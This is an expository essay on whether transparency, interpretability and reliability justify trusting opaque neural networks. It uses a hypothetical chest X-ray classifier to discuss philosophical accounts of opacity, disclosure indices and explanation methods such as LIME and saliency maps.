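# Transparency, interpretability and reliability as grounds for trusting neural networks

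## What trust in an opaque network rests on

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a reply, through a long series of simple calculations. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, produces the rules that connect the two by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the program's outputs fit a large set of examples. Hospitals, banks and laboratories act on these outputs, but usually neither they nor the manufacturer can trace how the program produced a particular one.

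People who rely on an opaque network tend to give one of three reasons: it is open to inspection (transparency), somebody can explain how it works (interpretability), or it has a good record (reliability). Each is a *ground for trust*, meaning evidence that makes it reasonable to rely on a network for a stated use. The evidence has to support a conclusion about the network's *quality*, which is its fitness for that use, including its accuracy, safety and fairness.

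### A network that reads chest X-rays

Suppose a company sells hospitals a network that flags X-rays likely to show a collapsed lung, so that a radiologist reads those first. A lung collapses when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. On an X-ray, the leaked air shows as a dark region without the fine markings of lung tissue, often with a thin line at its edge. A large collapse is an emergency, and a small one is easy to miss.

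The network receives each X-ray as a grid of 224 by 224 brightness values, about 50,000 numbers. It processes them in layers. Each unit in a layer takes some numbers *x* from the layer before, multiplies each by a stored number called a weight, *w*, adds the products and one further stored number *b*, and replaces a negative total with zero:

*y* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

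The results become the input of the next layer. After about fifty layers, the network produces one score between 0 and 1, and the software flags every X-ray that scores above 0.5.

The weights start out random. During training, the company runs the network on 100,000 X-rays labelled by radiologists. After each small batch, an algorithm calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have brought the scores closer to the labels, and adjusts the weight accordingly. When the scores stop improving, the company freezes the weights. It then runs the network on a test set of 5,000 labelled X-rays not used in training, 500 of which show a collapsed lung. The network flags 460 of those 500, and also flags 225 of the 4,500 that don't show one.

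All of this arithmetic is elementary, but there is a great deal of it. Suppose the network has 25 million weights and needs four billion multiplications to process one X-ray. A person doing one multiplication a second, day and night, would take about 127 years to finish the first patient. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, the philosophers of science Doboszewski and Elder (2026) cite the common view that no human can follow either the training or a single run of a deep network within a reasonable time.

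### Opacity

Many later writers start from the definition of opacity in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). A process is "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the steps that matter to the result. It is *essentially* opaque, a stronger condition, if the person could never know them all, given the kind of creature that person is.

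Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, which he compared with mathematical proofs. One mathematician may regard a step in a proof as part of what justifies the theorem, while another finds the same step so trivial that the proof could do without it. So what counts as a relevant element varies with the reader. Both readers, however, can go through the proof from beginning to end. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) explains the comparison by saying that this survey justifies them in accepting the result. Nobody can survey the computation behind a simulation or the X-ray network in this way.

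Since the definition is relative to a person, a network may be more opaque to a radiologist than to the engineer who built it. Doboszewski and Elder adopt Jenna Burrell's three sources of opacity: complexity, a lack of technical skill in the observer, and secrecy. Their example of secrecy is COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. Its documentation indicates that the model is simple enough to follow, but outsiders have no access to it. A competent statistician could understand COMPAS if it were published, whereas publishing the X-ray network would leave it about as opaque as before.

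It is less clear what knowledge a person lacks when a process is too complex. A full log of the computation would supply the individual steps, but it is harder to learn why those steps tend to end in the right answer. In an earlier book, which Durán quotes, Humphreys attributed the opacity to speed and held that a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down until a human could examine each step. On that view, the X-ray network is opaque only because examining every step would take 127 years. But Humphreys's 2009 paper quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. The printout would contain everything, yet nobody would be able to find the turbulence or the temperature in it. A radiologist with a complete list of the network's four billion products would likewise know every step, but not whether the score depends on the edge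 of the lung or on something else in the picture. Eric Winsberg comes closer to describing this difficulty when he writes, in a passage Doboszewski and Elder also quote, that climate modellers do not always understand which features of a model account for its successes and failures.

### Three grounds, each without the others

*Transparency* is access to facts about a system, such as its weights, code, training data, tests and changes. *Interpretability* is the degree to which a person can understand how or why a network produces its outputs. *Reliability* is a network's tendency to give correct outputs over a stated range of conditions. Three variants of the X-ray network show that a network can have some of these properties without the others, though people often speak as if they always occur together.

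Suppose first that the company puts the weights, code and training images on a public website. The network is then fully transparent, but nobody has worked out what any of its layers contribute. The company also trained it carelessly, and it misses half of all collapsed lungs. A radiologist who opens the weights file finds 25 million numbers and cannot tell from them whether to act on a flag.

Suppose a rival firm sells a tiny network whose few weights amount to one rule: flag the X-ray if the average brightness of the left and right sides of the chest differs by more than a tenth. The firm's engineers understand this rule completely but keep it from their customers. The rule is also a bad one, because a small collapse barely changes the average and a patient who stands slightly turned can trigger it. The engineers therefore have full understanding of a network that performs badly and whose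 rule the hospitals cannot access. Their understanding is still useful, because it shows them that they should not sell the network.

A third firm lets hospitals send in X-rays and returns only flags. Everything else is a trade secret, and the network is too complex for even the firm to explain. One hospital has its radiologists read every image as well, and after two years and 40,000 X-rays it finds that the flags were almost always right and that there were very few misses. This is strong evidence that the network is reliable for that hospital's patients and machines. Strictly speaking, the hospital also has a little transparency, since it has access to the network's record, which is important, but it can neither see nor understand how the network works.

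Transparency, interpretability and reliability do not guarantee one another, so anyone who infers one from another needs an argument for doing so. Doboszewski and Elder give such an argument for astronomy. They hold that scientists can establish the reliability of an opaque method for imaging black holes without examining its inner workings, provided that other methods independently check the results.

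### What NIST and Lipton mean by the words

Writers use these terms differently. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, says that they have no broadly agreed definitions. As a result, a hospital that asks for a "transparent" network may get something quite different from what it wanted.

In the United States, the official vocabulary comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) treats transparency as the availability of information about a system, from design decisions and training data to who decided to deploy it. It separates explainability, which concerns the mechanisms behind a system's operation, from interpretability, which concerns what an output means given the system's purpose. In its shorthand, transparency answers "what happened", explainability "how",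 and interpretability "why". For the X-ray network, transparency would be a log entry showing that version 3 gave this image a score of 0.83. Explainability would be an account of how the layers produced 0.83. Interpretability would be telling the radiologist that the score means a possible collapsed lung, and what in the image prompted it.

In the influential paper *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that researchers often called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and that the word covers several distinct ideas. Lipton's main distinction is between transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which draws useful information from a trained model without necessarily showing how it works. Transparency has three levels. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the weights and work through every calculation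 in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own. A training procedure is *algorithmically transparent* if, for example, there is a proof that it will settle on a single solution.

The network on the public website is largely transparent by NIST's standard but not at all by Lipton's, since nobody can simulate it and its weights have no intuitive meaning. The rival firm's brightness rule is transparent by Lipton's standard but not by NIST's. No family of models is inherently easier to simulate than the others. Lipton points out that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

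| Term | NIST, 2023 | Lipton | Meaning from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | How far information about a system and its outputs is available to people who interact with it | Understanding of how the model works, at the level of the whole, the parts or the training algorithm | Access to facts about a system |
| Explainability, explanation | An account of the mechanisms behind the system's operation | Post-hoc: useful information about a trained model, with or without its mechanism | A description, simpler than the network, of what produces its outputs |
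| Interpretability | What an output means, given the system's purpose | No single meaning; covers both transparency and post-hoc explanation | The degree to which a person can understand how or why a network produces its outputs |
| Reliability | Performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions | No separate definition | A tendency to give correct outputs over a stated range of conditions |

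The last column uses NIST's meaning of transparency because we need a word for access that does not imply understanding. Its definition of interpretability is closer to Lipton's broad use and covers both the "how" and the "why" that NIST separates. Its definition of reliability is narrower than NIST's in one respect, since it covers correct outputs but not server uptime. Mittelstadt instead uses interpretability for how a model functions and transparency for how people design, test and govern it.

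None of this vocabulary is settled. A draft by NIST (2021) tied transparency to whether the output gives enough information to judge compliance, and interpretability to whether people can use the output to make a meaningful decision. NIST had changed its definitions by the time it published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), and as of early December 2026 it was revising that framework. The name of the technology is changing too. Following an executive order of October 2026, the agency that supervises US national banks now writes "Super Intelligence" in its guidance where it used to write "Artificial Intelligence" (OCC, 2026). Lipton's scheme has lasted better among researchers. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability "an ill-defined concept" and sorts models by Lipton's three levels.

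### What people rely on, and whom they trust

Trusting a neural network can mean trusting a single output, the model in a particular use, or the institution that runs it. We can have good evidence for trusting one of these but poor evidence for trusting another.

The network classified 4,735 of the 5,000 test images correctly, or about 95 per cent, but only 460 of its 685 flags were right, or about 67 per cent. The radiologist with a flagged X-ray on the screen therefore faces about a one-in-three chance that the flag is wrong, even if the image is just like those in the test set. Lipton argues that when people decide whether to hand over control to a model, it matters which cases it gets right as well as how many. On his account, they lose nothing by leaving the task to a model that errs only where humans err too, but if it errs on cases that humans find easy, there may always be an advantage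 in having a human supervise it.

The intended use matters as much, because a network's quality depends on what it is used for, even when its weights stay the same. The network missed 40 of the 500 collapsed lungs. If it only decides which X-rays a radiologist reads first, those 40 patients wait longer. If the hospital sends patients home whenever the network doesn't flag their X-rays, those 40 go home with an untreated collapsed lung.

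Trust also rests on the hospital, which chose the threshold, decides who reads the unflagged images, and may or may not notice when a new X-ray machine arrives. A patient has never heard of the network and depends entirely on the hospital's staff. This dependence involves trust in a fuller sense, which Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe as reliance plus an "extra factor". Patients rely on a physician's training to produce a correct diagnosis, but they also expect the physician to act in their interest. A patient whom the physician lets down may feel betrayed and may demand an apology, which it would make no sense to demand from a car that won't start. The entry on trust in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this test to Annette Baier, who held that people feel betrayed when trust fails but only disappointed when reliance does.

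Philosophers disagree about what the extra factor is (candidates include goodwill, commitment and responsibility) and whether a machine could have it. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) doubts that a tool can have the commitments and obligations that would make it trustworthy, and compares relying on a tool to a climber's reliance on a rope. Durán and Pozzi survey other philosophers who attribute minimal agency to AI systems, or who define trust in AI as merely relying on a system without monitoring it. Others hold that what looks like trust in an AI system is really trust in its designers and developers. This last view fits the X-ray case well, because the hospital and the company have obligations to the patient and the network has none.

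Researchers who study how people work with AI distinguish trust from reliance differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reports that they generally treat trust as a user's subjective attitude and reliance as observable behaviour, so someone may rely on a system without trusting it much. Neither is evidence of quality. Durán and Pozzi mention Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over twenty years without any medical qualification, very likely with her patients' trust. A hospital may likewise rely on the X-ray network at night because it has no radiologist on duty. That may be sensible, but the lack of an alternative doesn't make the network's flags more accurate. A ground for trust, in the sense defined at the start, has to be evidence, and it supports reliance. Trust in the fuller sense belongs with the people responsible for the network.

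### Seeing how it works and seeing that it works

Durán distinguishes justification internal to an algorithm from justification external to it, according to where the evidence comes from. Internal justification comes from revealing or explaining the functions, values and properties that produce an output. External justification comes from evidence that the process yields accurate outputs, regardless of how it works inside. The reader of a proof has internal justification, while someone who takes a temperature with a thermometer without knowing how it works has external justification.

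Two radiologists could accept the same flag for different reasons. One has seen an engineer demonstrate that the score depends on the thin line at the lung's edge and the missing markings beyond it, which are the signs a radiologist would look for. This radiologist still needs some assurance that the network detects those signs accurately and that nothing else in the image affects the score. The other has seen only the test results, and needs a reason to think that future patients will resemble the 5,000 in the test set.

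Humphreys abandoned the internal route for computational science, arguing that humans cannot keep up with the speed of the machines, and turned to a version of process reliabilism, a theory in epistemology that Durán traces to Alvin Goldman. On this theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly yields true beliefs. In computational reliabilism, the version for algorithms, an output is justified if a reliable algorithm produced it, whether or not anyone can follow the algorithm. Scientific instruments provide the precedent. Humphreys notes that philosophers of science have long asked whether users must know what happens between an instrument's input and its output to know that it shows something real. Doboszewski and Elder cite the microscope as evidence that users don't need this knowledge.

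Interpretability is an internal ground for trust, and reliability is an external one. Transparency can support either. A company that publishes its weights gives outsiders material for an internal justification, if they can make sense of it, while one that publishes its test results and error logs but not its weights gives them material for an external justification. Both could call themselves transparent, so a hospital would have to ask each company which facts it had released and what anyone could check with them.

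## What transparency allows others to check

The checks a hospital can make with a company's disclosures depend on what it wants to know. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm as a whole, meaning the high-level rules the program follows to turn inputs into outputs. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data. All three involve understanding, so they demand more than transparency as used here, which means only access.

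The X-ray company's engineers know the training algorithm because they chose it, but nobody knows the algorithm that training produced (which features the network detects in an image and how it weighs them). Functional transparency would require somebody to establish, for example, that the network flags an X-ray when a thin line appears with no lung markings beyond it.

Structural transparency can expose a different kind of fault. Suppose the code that shrinks each X-ray to 224 by 224 values also trims a strip off the top. When a patient stands, the air from a small lung collapse tends to collect at the top of the chest, so the code sometimes removes the evidence before the network receives the image. A programmer could find the fault by reading the code, without learning anything about how the network recognises a collapsed lung.

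Other faults appear only in a particular run. Some X-ray machines store air as dark and others store it as bright, and a note in the file records which convention applies. If a new machine's note gets lost, the network receives a negative of the image. The algorithm and the code are unchanged, and only somebody who looks at the image that reached the network will find the problem. Creel's own example is a telescope carried by a balloon, where cosmic rays can flip stored bits and corrupt the data.

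Creel argues that a person can have any one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. So a hospital that wants to know why yesterday's flags were wrong should ask for yesterday's input files before the weights.

### Secrecy, skill and scale

Jenna Burrell set out three sources of opacity in *How the machine thinks* (2016), including secrecy and a lack of technical skill. Disclosure removes secrecy by definition. It doesn't directly help a radiologist who can't read code, but it lets the hospital hire somebody who can.

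Publication can't remove the opacity that comes from a system's complexity, or scale. In a passage that Creel quotes, Burrell traces this opacity to a mismatch between optimisation in many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, suggest that the best way to make a system transparent varies with the source of its opacity.

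A network's size makes its weights hard to read, but not its test results, its change log or the description of its training data. A company therefore can't justify publishing nothing on the grounds that nobody could understand the network.

### Fully specified and still not understood

Write *f*₁ for the calculation in the first layer of the X-ray network, *f*₂ for the second, and so on. The score for an image *x* is then

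*s* = *f*₅₀(… *f*₂(*f*₁(*x*)) …)

Once the company publishes the weights and code, anyone with a computer can calculate *s* for any X-ray. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, grants that deep networks are "fully transparent" in this mathematical sense, but holds that their logic is "largely semantically unintelligible". In general, nobody can translate the formula into statements about its subject matter.

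Duede contrasts this with a simple linear regression. For example, a formula might predict the days a patient needs to recover as 2 + 0.05 × age + 0.1 × percentage of the lung collapsed. Each variable stands for something a doctor can observe, and each coefficient gives the size of that variable's effect. A typical weight in the X-ray network might multiply the output of one unit by 0.037, but it has no comparable interpretation in terms of lungs.

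Tracing an image through the layers would not fill the gap, just as Weinberg's printout does not reveal the turbulence in the glass of water. Creel adds that following a single path isn't enough to understand the whole, since some paths are trivial, such as one that leads from a faulty input straight to an error message.

To explain what makes networks opaque, Søgaard (2024) first distinguishes two kinds of opacity in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*. A network is *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it produces a given output from a given input. It is *training-opaque* if they cannot say how, in general, its weights resulted from its training data. For the X-ray network, inference-opacity concerns what in the image raised the score to 0.83, and training-opacity concerns how the 100,000 training images led the network to respond to that feature.

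Søgaard then takes models that people generally regard as transparent, such as a small decision tree (a flowchart of simple questions), and gives them the properties of a neural network one at a time. An enormous tree is inference-opaque because nobody can keep track of a million nested questions. Continuous numbers, nonlinear steps and internal variables with no obvious meaning don't make a model inference-opaque. Physicists, for example, treat mass as a single quantity without confusion, although it is volume multiplied by density.

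This is in tension with Duede's emphasis on missing meaning. One could object that "mass" is helpful because physicists know what it stands for, whereas a unit that combines thousands of others has no such name. Søgaard would reply that the problem is again the number of things combined, and proposes, though without proof, that no small model is inference-opaque. The dispute makes little difference for the published X-ray network, since publishing it doesn't make it smaller or label its units.

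Disclosure can do more about training-opacity, which Søgaard attributes to training in small batches whose order affects the result. Even a network with two weights is training-opaque if nobody recorded the order. Suppose the company trained on batches of 50 images and went through the whole set 60 times. That makes 120,000 rounds of adjustment to 25 million weights, or three trillion adjustments. If it kept the starting weights, the code and the order of the batches, others could rerun the training, with small differences between computers, and examine any stage. They would still have to summarise three trillion adjustments, which Søgaard expects to be harder than summarising the finished network.

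### What outsiders can do with documents and access

The most useful disclosures often don't involve the model's weights. Developers already have standard documents for some of them: model cards for trained models, datasheets for datasets, and factsheets for the risks and compliance of whole systems. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on testing generative models for fairness, none of these formats makes the test procedure central. The checks below require different disclosures.

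| Check | What outsiders need | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the company's test | Use of the network, the test images and labels, the scoring code, the threshold | Whether the test images resemble a hospital's own patients |
| Repeat the training | Training images and labels, code and settings, starting weights, order of the batches | Whether the labels were right |
| Search for test data in the training set | Both sets of images, with patient identifiers | Whether the network relies on a quirk that both sets share |
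| Run a new test | Use of the network, fresh labelled X-rays, permission to publish | How the network does on other kinds of cases |
| Detect an unannounced change | Version numbers, a change log, a way to compare versions | Whether the version in use was good to begin with |
| Assign responsibility | Instructions for use, records of who approved what, logs of outputs and of what staff did with them | Whether anybody can enforce the finding |

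Repeating a test exposes invented figures and scoring errors. It exposes more problems if the second team uses independently written software. Creel describes how scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, ran the same model in two standard cosmology packages and compared the results. They found coding errors that users of the packages had not known about.

Searching the training set for overlap with the test set can show that an accurate figure is misleading. Suppose 200 of the 500 collapsed lungs in the company's test set belong to patients whose earlier X-rays were in the training set. The network flagged 198 of those 200, but only 262 of the other 300. The company correctly reports finding 460 of 500, or 92 per cent. For patients who were not in the training set, however, the rate was 87 per cent, which nobody could calculate from the published total. Medical privacy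 may prevent the company from releasing the images, but the company can let an auditor search them. *Position* similarly allows for closed data, provided the developer documents the procedure and the restrictions well enough for others to judge how far to believe the result.

A new test may need very little disclosure. The hospital that compared 40,000 flags with its radiologists' readings only needed to use the network. Outsiders who aren't customers need more, such as the company's policy on suing researchers who test its model in good faith. Whether a company publishes that policy is one of the indicators in Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores AI developers on what they disclose. When a company does its own testing, readers need to know what it left out. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for test reports, has entries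 for evaluations that the developer ran but didn't report, and for results from a version other than the released one.

After an update, a hospital's old test results may no longer apply to the network in use, so the hospital needs a way to detect changes. It can use a hash, a short string that a standard program calculates from a file and that almost certainly changes if any part of the file does. The company publishes the hash of its weights file, and the hospital compares it with the hash of its own copy. If the network runs on the company's servers, the hospital has no file to check, but it can resubmit the same 200 X-rays every month and compare the scores. Matching weights don't rule out other changes, since the company could lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 without changing the weights. Companies can also change their policies without disclosing it, and *Silent Revision* (2026)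 examines such changes to the safety frameworks of leading AI developers.

### Why disclosure is not a verdict

People may or may not carry out these checks. A company's disclosure of its records supports the conclusion that its network is good only if someone competent examines the records and finds that they support the intended use. The company that published everything about a network that misses half of all collapsed lungs was transparent, but its records were strong evidence against using the network.

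When buyers read what companies publish, openness can be some indirect evidence that a network is good, because a company with a bad one would prefer to hide it. But companies also have other reasons to disclose. Wan and colleagues found that developers who sell mainly to businesses were considerably more transparent than other developers, which may reflect what their customers demand rather than how good their models are.

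The documents may also have gaps. *ES-Trace* (2026) scored the model cards of 26 models that can write code on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing. Mean scores were above 3.5 for five aspects, including accuracy and licensing, and below 0.5 for six. Every card scored zero on fair wages. A blank in a model card is hard to interpret, because the developer may have found no problem, found one and omitted it, or never looked.

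Even complete documents may go unread. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, discuss users who cannot tell why a system now gives a different output for the same input. Sometimes nobody recorded the relevant facts, but they may also be in technical files that a clinician has no realistic chance of reading during acute care, or in a form the clinician can't use. Announcing every change would make this worse by burying the important ones, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds under which users hear about a change only if it is large enough to affect how they should rely on the system. That seems right for a radiologist, though it gives considerable power to whoever sets the thresholds, and an auditor would still want the full log.

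In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) likewise want companies to ask who a disclosure is for and what decision it might inform. They have a stake in this, since Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope consults for it. Their advice is still sensible. A radiologist, for instance, needs to know which patients the network tends to miss.

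### Transparency as a condition of accountability

Transparency also helps establish who is answerable when a network fails, even if the network is good. Suppose the X-ray network is excellent, but it fails to flag one patient's collapsed lung and the hospital sends the patient home. Perhaps the company trained it on too few X-rays of patients lying down, the hospital used it to discharge patients when the instructions only allowed it to sort the reading queue, or a technician connected a machine that sends negatives. Different people are answerable in each case, and investigators need the training records, the instructions and the run logs to tell the cases apart. If the records stay secret, the patient has to accept the word of people with an interest in the answer. Everyone already agrees that the network was wrong this time, so evidence that it is right 99 per cent of the time doesn't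 help settle who is answerable.

On this argument, others need records of what people did much more than an explanation of the network's inner workings. We treat doctors the same way. Søgaard imagines a doctor, Mary, whose sleep apnoea patients have all happened to have bushy eyebrows. When Mary diagnoses sleep apnoea in another patient with bushy eyebrows, nobody can establish whether the eyebrows influenced her, and she may not know herself. Søgaard concludes that humans are more opaque than neural networks, whose every calculation could at least be printed out. Yet a hospital can hold Mary to account, because it has her notes and the test results and can ask whether a competent doctor would have reached the same diagnosis.

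The data also matter to accountability. Creel discusses the scores courts use to predict reoffending, which often rely on how many times a person has been arrested. Where the police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same offence, the scores reflect that difference. A defendant could not discover this from the algorithm or the code, and would need to know how the data were collected.

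Accountability also requires a court, regulator or employer with the power to demand answers and act on them. A patient who learns who was at fault gains little if there is nowhere to take the complaint. Disclosure to such a body can matter more for accountability than disclosure to the public, and it threatens other patients' privacy less.

### How much developers disclose

The most detailed measurements cover foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products, rather than specialised networks like the one for X-rays. For the latest edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from December 2025, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13 on 100 indicators: 34 on the resources used to build a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use and effects. Seven companies submitted their own reports. The researchers compiled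 the other six, using an AI agent to help find information and manually reviewing what it found.

| Edition | Companies | Mean score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were in the middle, averaging 36. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or their efforts to reduce those risks.

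The fall from 58 to 41 overstates the change in companies' behaviour. According to the project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers replaced some indicators and raised the standard for others. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 and withheld them in 2025.

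The total score is also a poor guide to what outsiders can check, because a company gets the same credit for disclosing its water use as for disclosing the overlap between its training and test data. No company disclosed that overlap adequately. Most published some test results, but often without enough detail for anyone else to reproduce them. A buyer who wants to verify a developer's claims about accuracy should therefore look at the indicators for data overlap and reproducibility rather than the ranking.

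Developers have since replaced many of the models in the index, which included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. *MÖVE* (2026), a newer comparison of models for the German public sector, scored 39 models from 13 providers on 21 documentation questions based on the EU's AI Act. The mean was 26.9 out of 42. The highest score, 38, went to Apertus 70B, which its Swiss developers designed with the Act in mind. The questions differ from the index's, so the higher average doesn't show that disclosure has improved. Since August 2025, the AI Act has also required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content.

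Developers can release a model's weights and disclose little else. DeepSeek and Alibaba released theirs but scored only 32 and 26 on the index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Outsiders can run and test these models, but they can't repeat the training or search the training set for test questions. Fuller release is possible, at least with public money. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code.

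## How explanations of a network are made and tested

Publishing a network's weights lets outsiders study it, but someone still has to turn 25 million numbers into an explanation people can follow. Researchers have four main ways to get one. They can replace the network with a model simple enough to read, attribute an output to parts of the input, or search inside the network for the parts that carry out a behaviour. If the system writes ordinary language, they can also read the explanation it generates of how it reached an answer.

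An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what the network actually computes. Suppose an engineer tells a radiologist that the network gave an X-ray a score of 0.83 because of the thin line at the lung's edge. The radiologist, who also looks for that line, will probably accept the explanation. But if the score would still have been 0.83 without the line, the explanation was unfaithful, however sensible it sounded. Researchers can make the same mistake. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, finds that the field often accepts a method because its results look plausible, without testing it rigorously.

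Some philosophers use "explanation" more broadly. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) argues that a full list of a network's units and what each one does already explains its output, just as a list of molecules and their activities explains how a cell makes proteins. A complex explanation is harder to understand, but it is still an explanation. The radiologist needs an *interpretation*, which the paper defines as a second, more understandable explanation derived from the first. Deriving it usually loses some information, and tests of faithfulness are meant to measure how much.

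### Models simple enough to read

A hospital can avoid that loss by using a model that people can read directly. Suppose a radiographer records three facts about each patient, and a scoring sheet gives 3 points for a thin line inside the chest wall, 3 for missing lung markings and 1 for a recent chest injury. The hospital flags everyone with 4 points or more. Anyone can see from the sheet that an injury alone never triggers a flag, and that a line triggers one only alongside another sign. The sheet is a complete explanation of every flag because it is the whole model.

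This works only if the sheet is short. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, calls a model *fathomable* if a person can take in all of it at once, which Lipton calls simulatability, and *intelligible* if a person can at least inspect it piece by piece. A sheet with 2,000 entries would be intelligible but not fathomable. The X-ray network is neither, because the effect of one brightness value depends on thousands of others.

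In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin gives the best-known argument for preferring readable models. She points out that a simplified explanation of a complex model must disagree with the model somewhere, since otherwise the hospital could use the explanation instead. If a simple rule gives the same answer as the X-ray network on 95 per cent of the 5,000 test images, it misdescribes the network's decision on the other 250. Even on the 4,750 where the answers match, the rule may rely on different features of the image.

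Rudin also denies that readable models are usually less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful variables, such as a person's age or number of past arrests, a carefully built simple model often predicts about as well as a complex one. If so, a court or hospital that uses the complex model gets a less understandable model without better predictions. Erasmus and colleagues cite this as one way to reject the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

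The claim about accuracy is harder to extend to X-rays, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. The scoring sheet avoids this problem by having a radiographer find the line first, which is most of the work the hospital wanted the network to do. Barez and colleagues describe a compromise called a *concept bottleneck model*, which has to route its computation through concepts that people have chosen. One part of the network would estimate whether there is a line and whether markings are missing, and a short rule would combine the two estimates. A radiologist could read the rule and dispute either estimate, but the part that detects the line would be as opaque as before.

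Zerilli disagrees with Rudin about how much faithfulness matters. People assess one another's decisions by stated reasons, such as a judge's belief that an offender felt remorse, without asking what happened in the judge's brain. Zerilli follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in noting that we predict a chess computer best by treating it as a player that wants to win and knows the rules. Such an explanation is often enough to assess whether a decision is justified, provided that it matches the system's behaviour. If the network's flags stop following the line that supposedly explains them, the radiologist should reject the explanation. An engineer who wants to repair the network needs to know about its mechanism even if the explanation matches its behaviour.

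### Crediting a score to parts of the image

*Attribution* methods estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a network's output, without changing the network. One of the most widely used is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016. LIME doesn't require access to the network's weights. It makes many altered copies of one input, runs the network on them, and fits a simple formula to the scores.

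For an X-ray, LIME would cut the image into a few dozen regions and make perhaps a thousand copies with random regions greyed out. The arithmetic is easier to follow with two regions, the thin line and the dark area beyond it. Let *z*₁ be 1 if the line is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and let *z*₂ do the same for the dark area. LIME looks for a formula

*s* ≈ *c*₀ + *c*₁*z*₁ + *c*₂*z*₂

and chooses the three numbers *c* that make the total of *weight* × (*network's score* − *formula's score*)² as small as possible. Copies that differ more from the original get less weight, since the formula only has to describe the network near this one image. If each hidden region halves the weight, the results might look like this:

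| Copy of the X-ray | Weight | Network's score | Formula's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 1 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Line hidden | ½ | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Dark area hidden | ½ | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Both hidden | ¼ | 0.10 | −0.10 |

The best formula is *s* ≈ −0.10 + 0.45*z*₁ + 0.43*z*₂. From it, the radiologist correctly learns that both regions raised the score by similar amounts. But the line adds 0.60 when the dark area is visible and only 0.15 when it isn't, because this network responds strongly only to the two signs together. The formula adds 0.45 for the line in both cases. For the last copy, it also gives a negative score, which the network cannot produce.

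The result also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the network. If the weights fell more steeply, the line's coefficient would rise towards 0.60. Someone must also choose where to cut the image and what to put in the gaps. An X-ray with grey patches is unlike anything in the training set, so the network's scores for such images may reveal little about how it scores real X-rays. Even a good formula covers only one X-ray. Barez and colleagues leave LIME mostly outside their survey because it identifies which inputs matter but not the computations that connect them to the output.

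A *saliency map* has the same limitation. For each pixel, a computer calculates how quickly the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter, then displays the most influential pixels as a heat map over the image. Radiologists can take in such a map at a glance, so a misleading one is dangerous.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several ways of drawing these maps. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and drew the maps again. This destroys what the network learned, so a map that depicts that learning should change a great deal. Maps that used the plain calculation above did change. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that gives sharper pictures, changed little even when the upper layers were random, because the method was largely picking out edges in the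 image.

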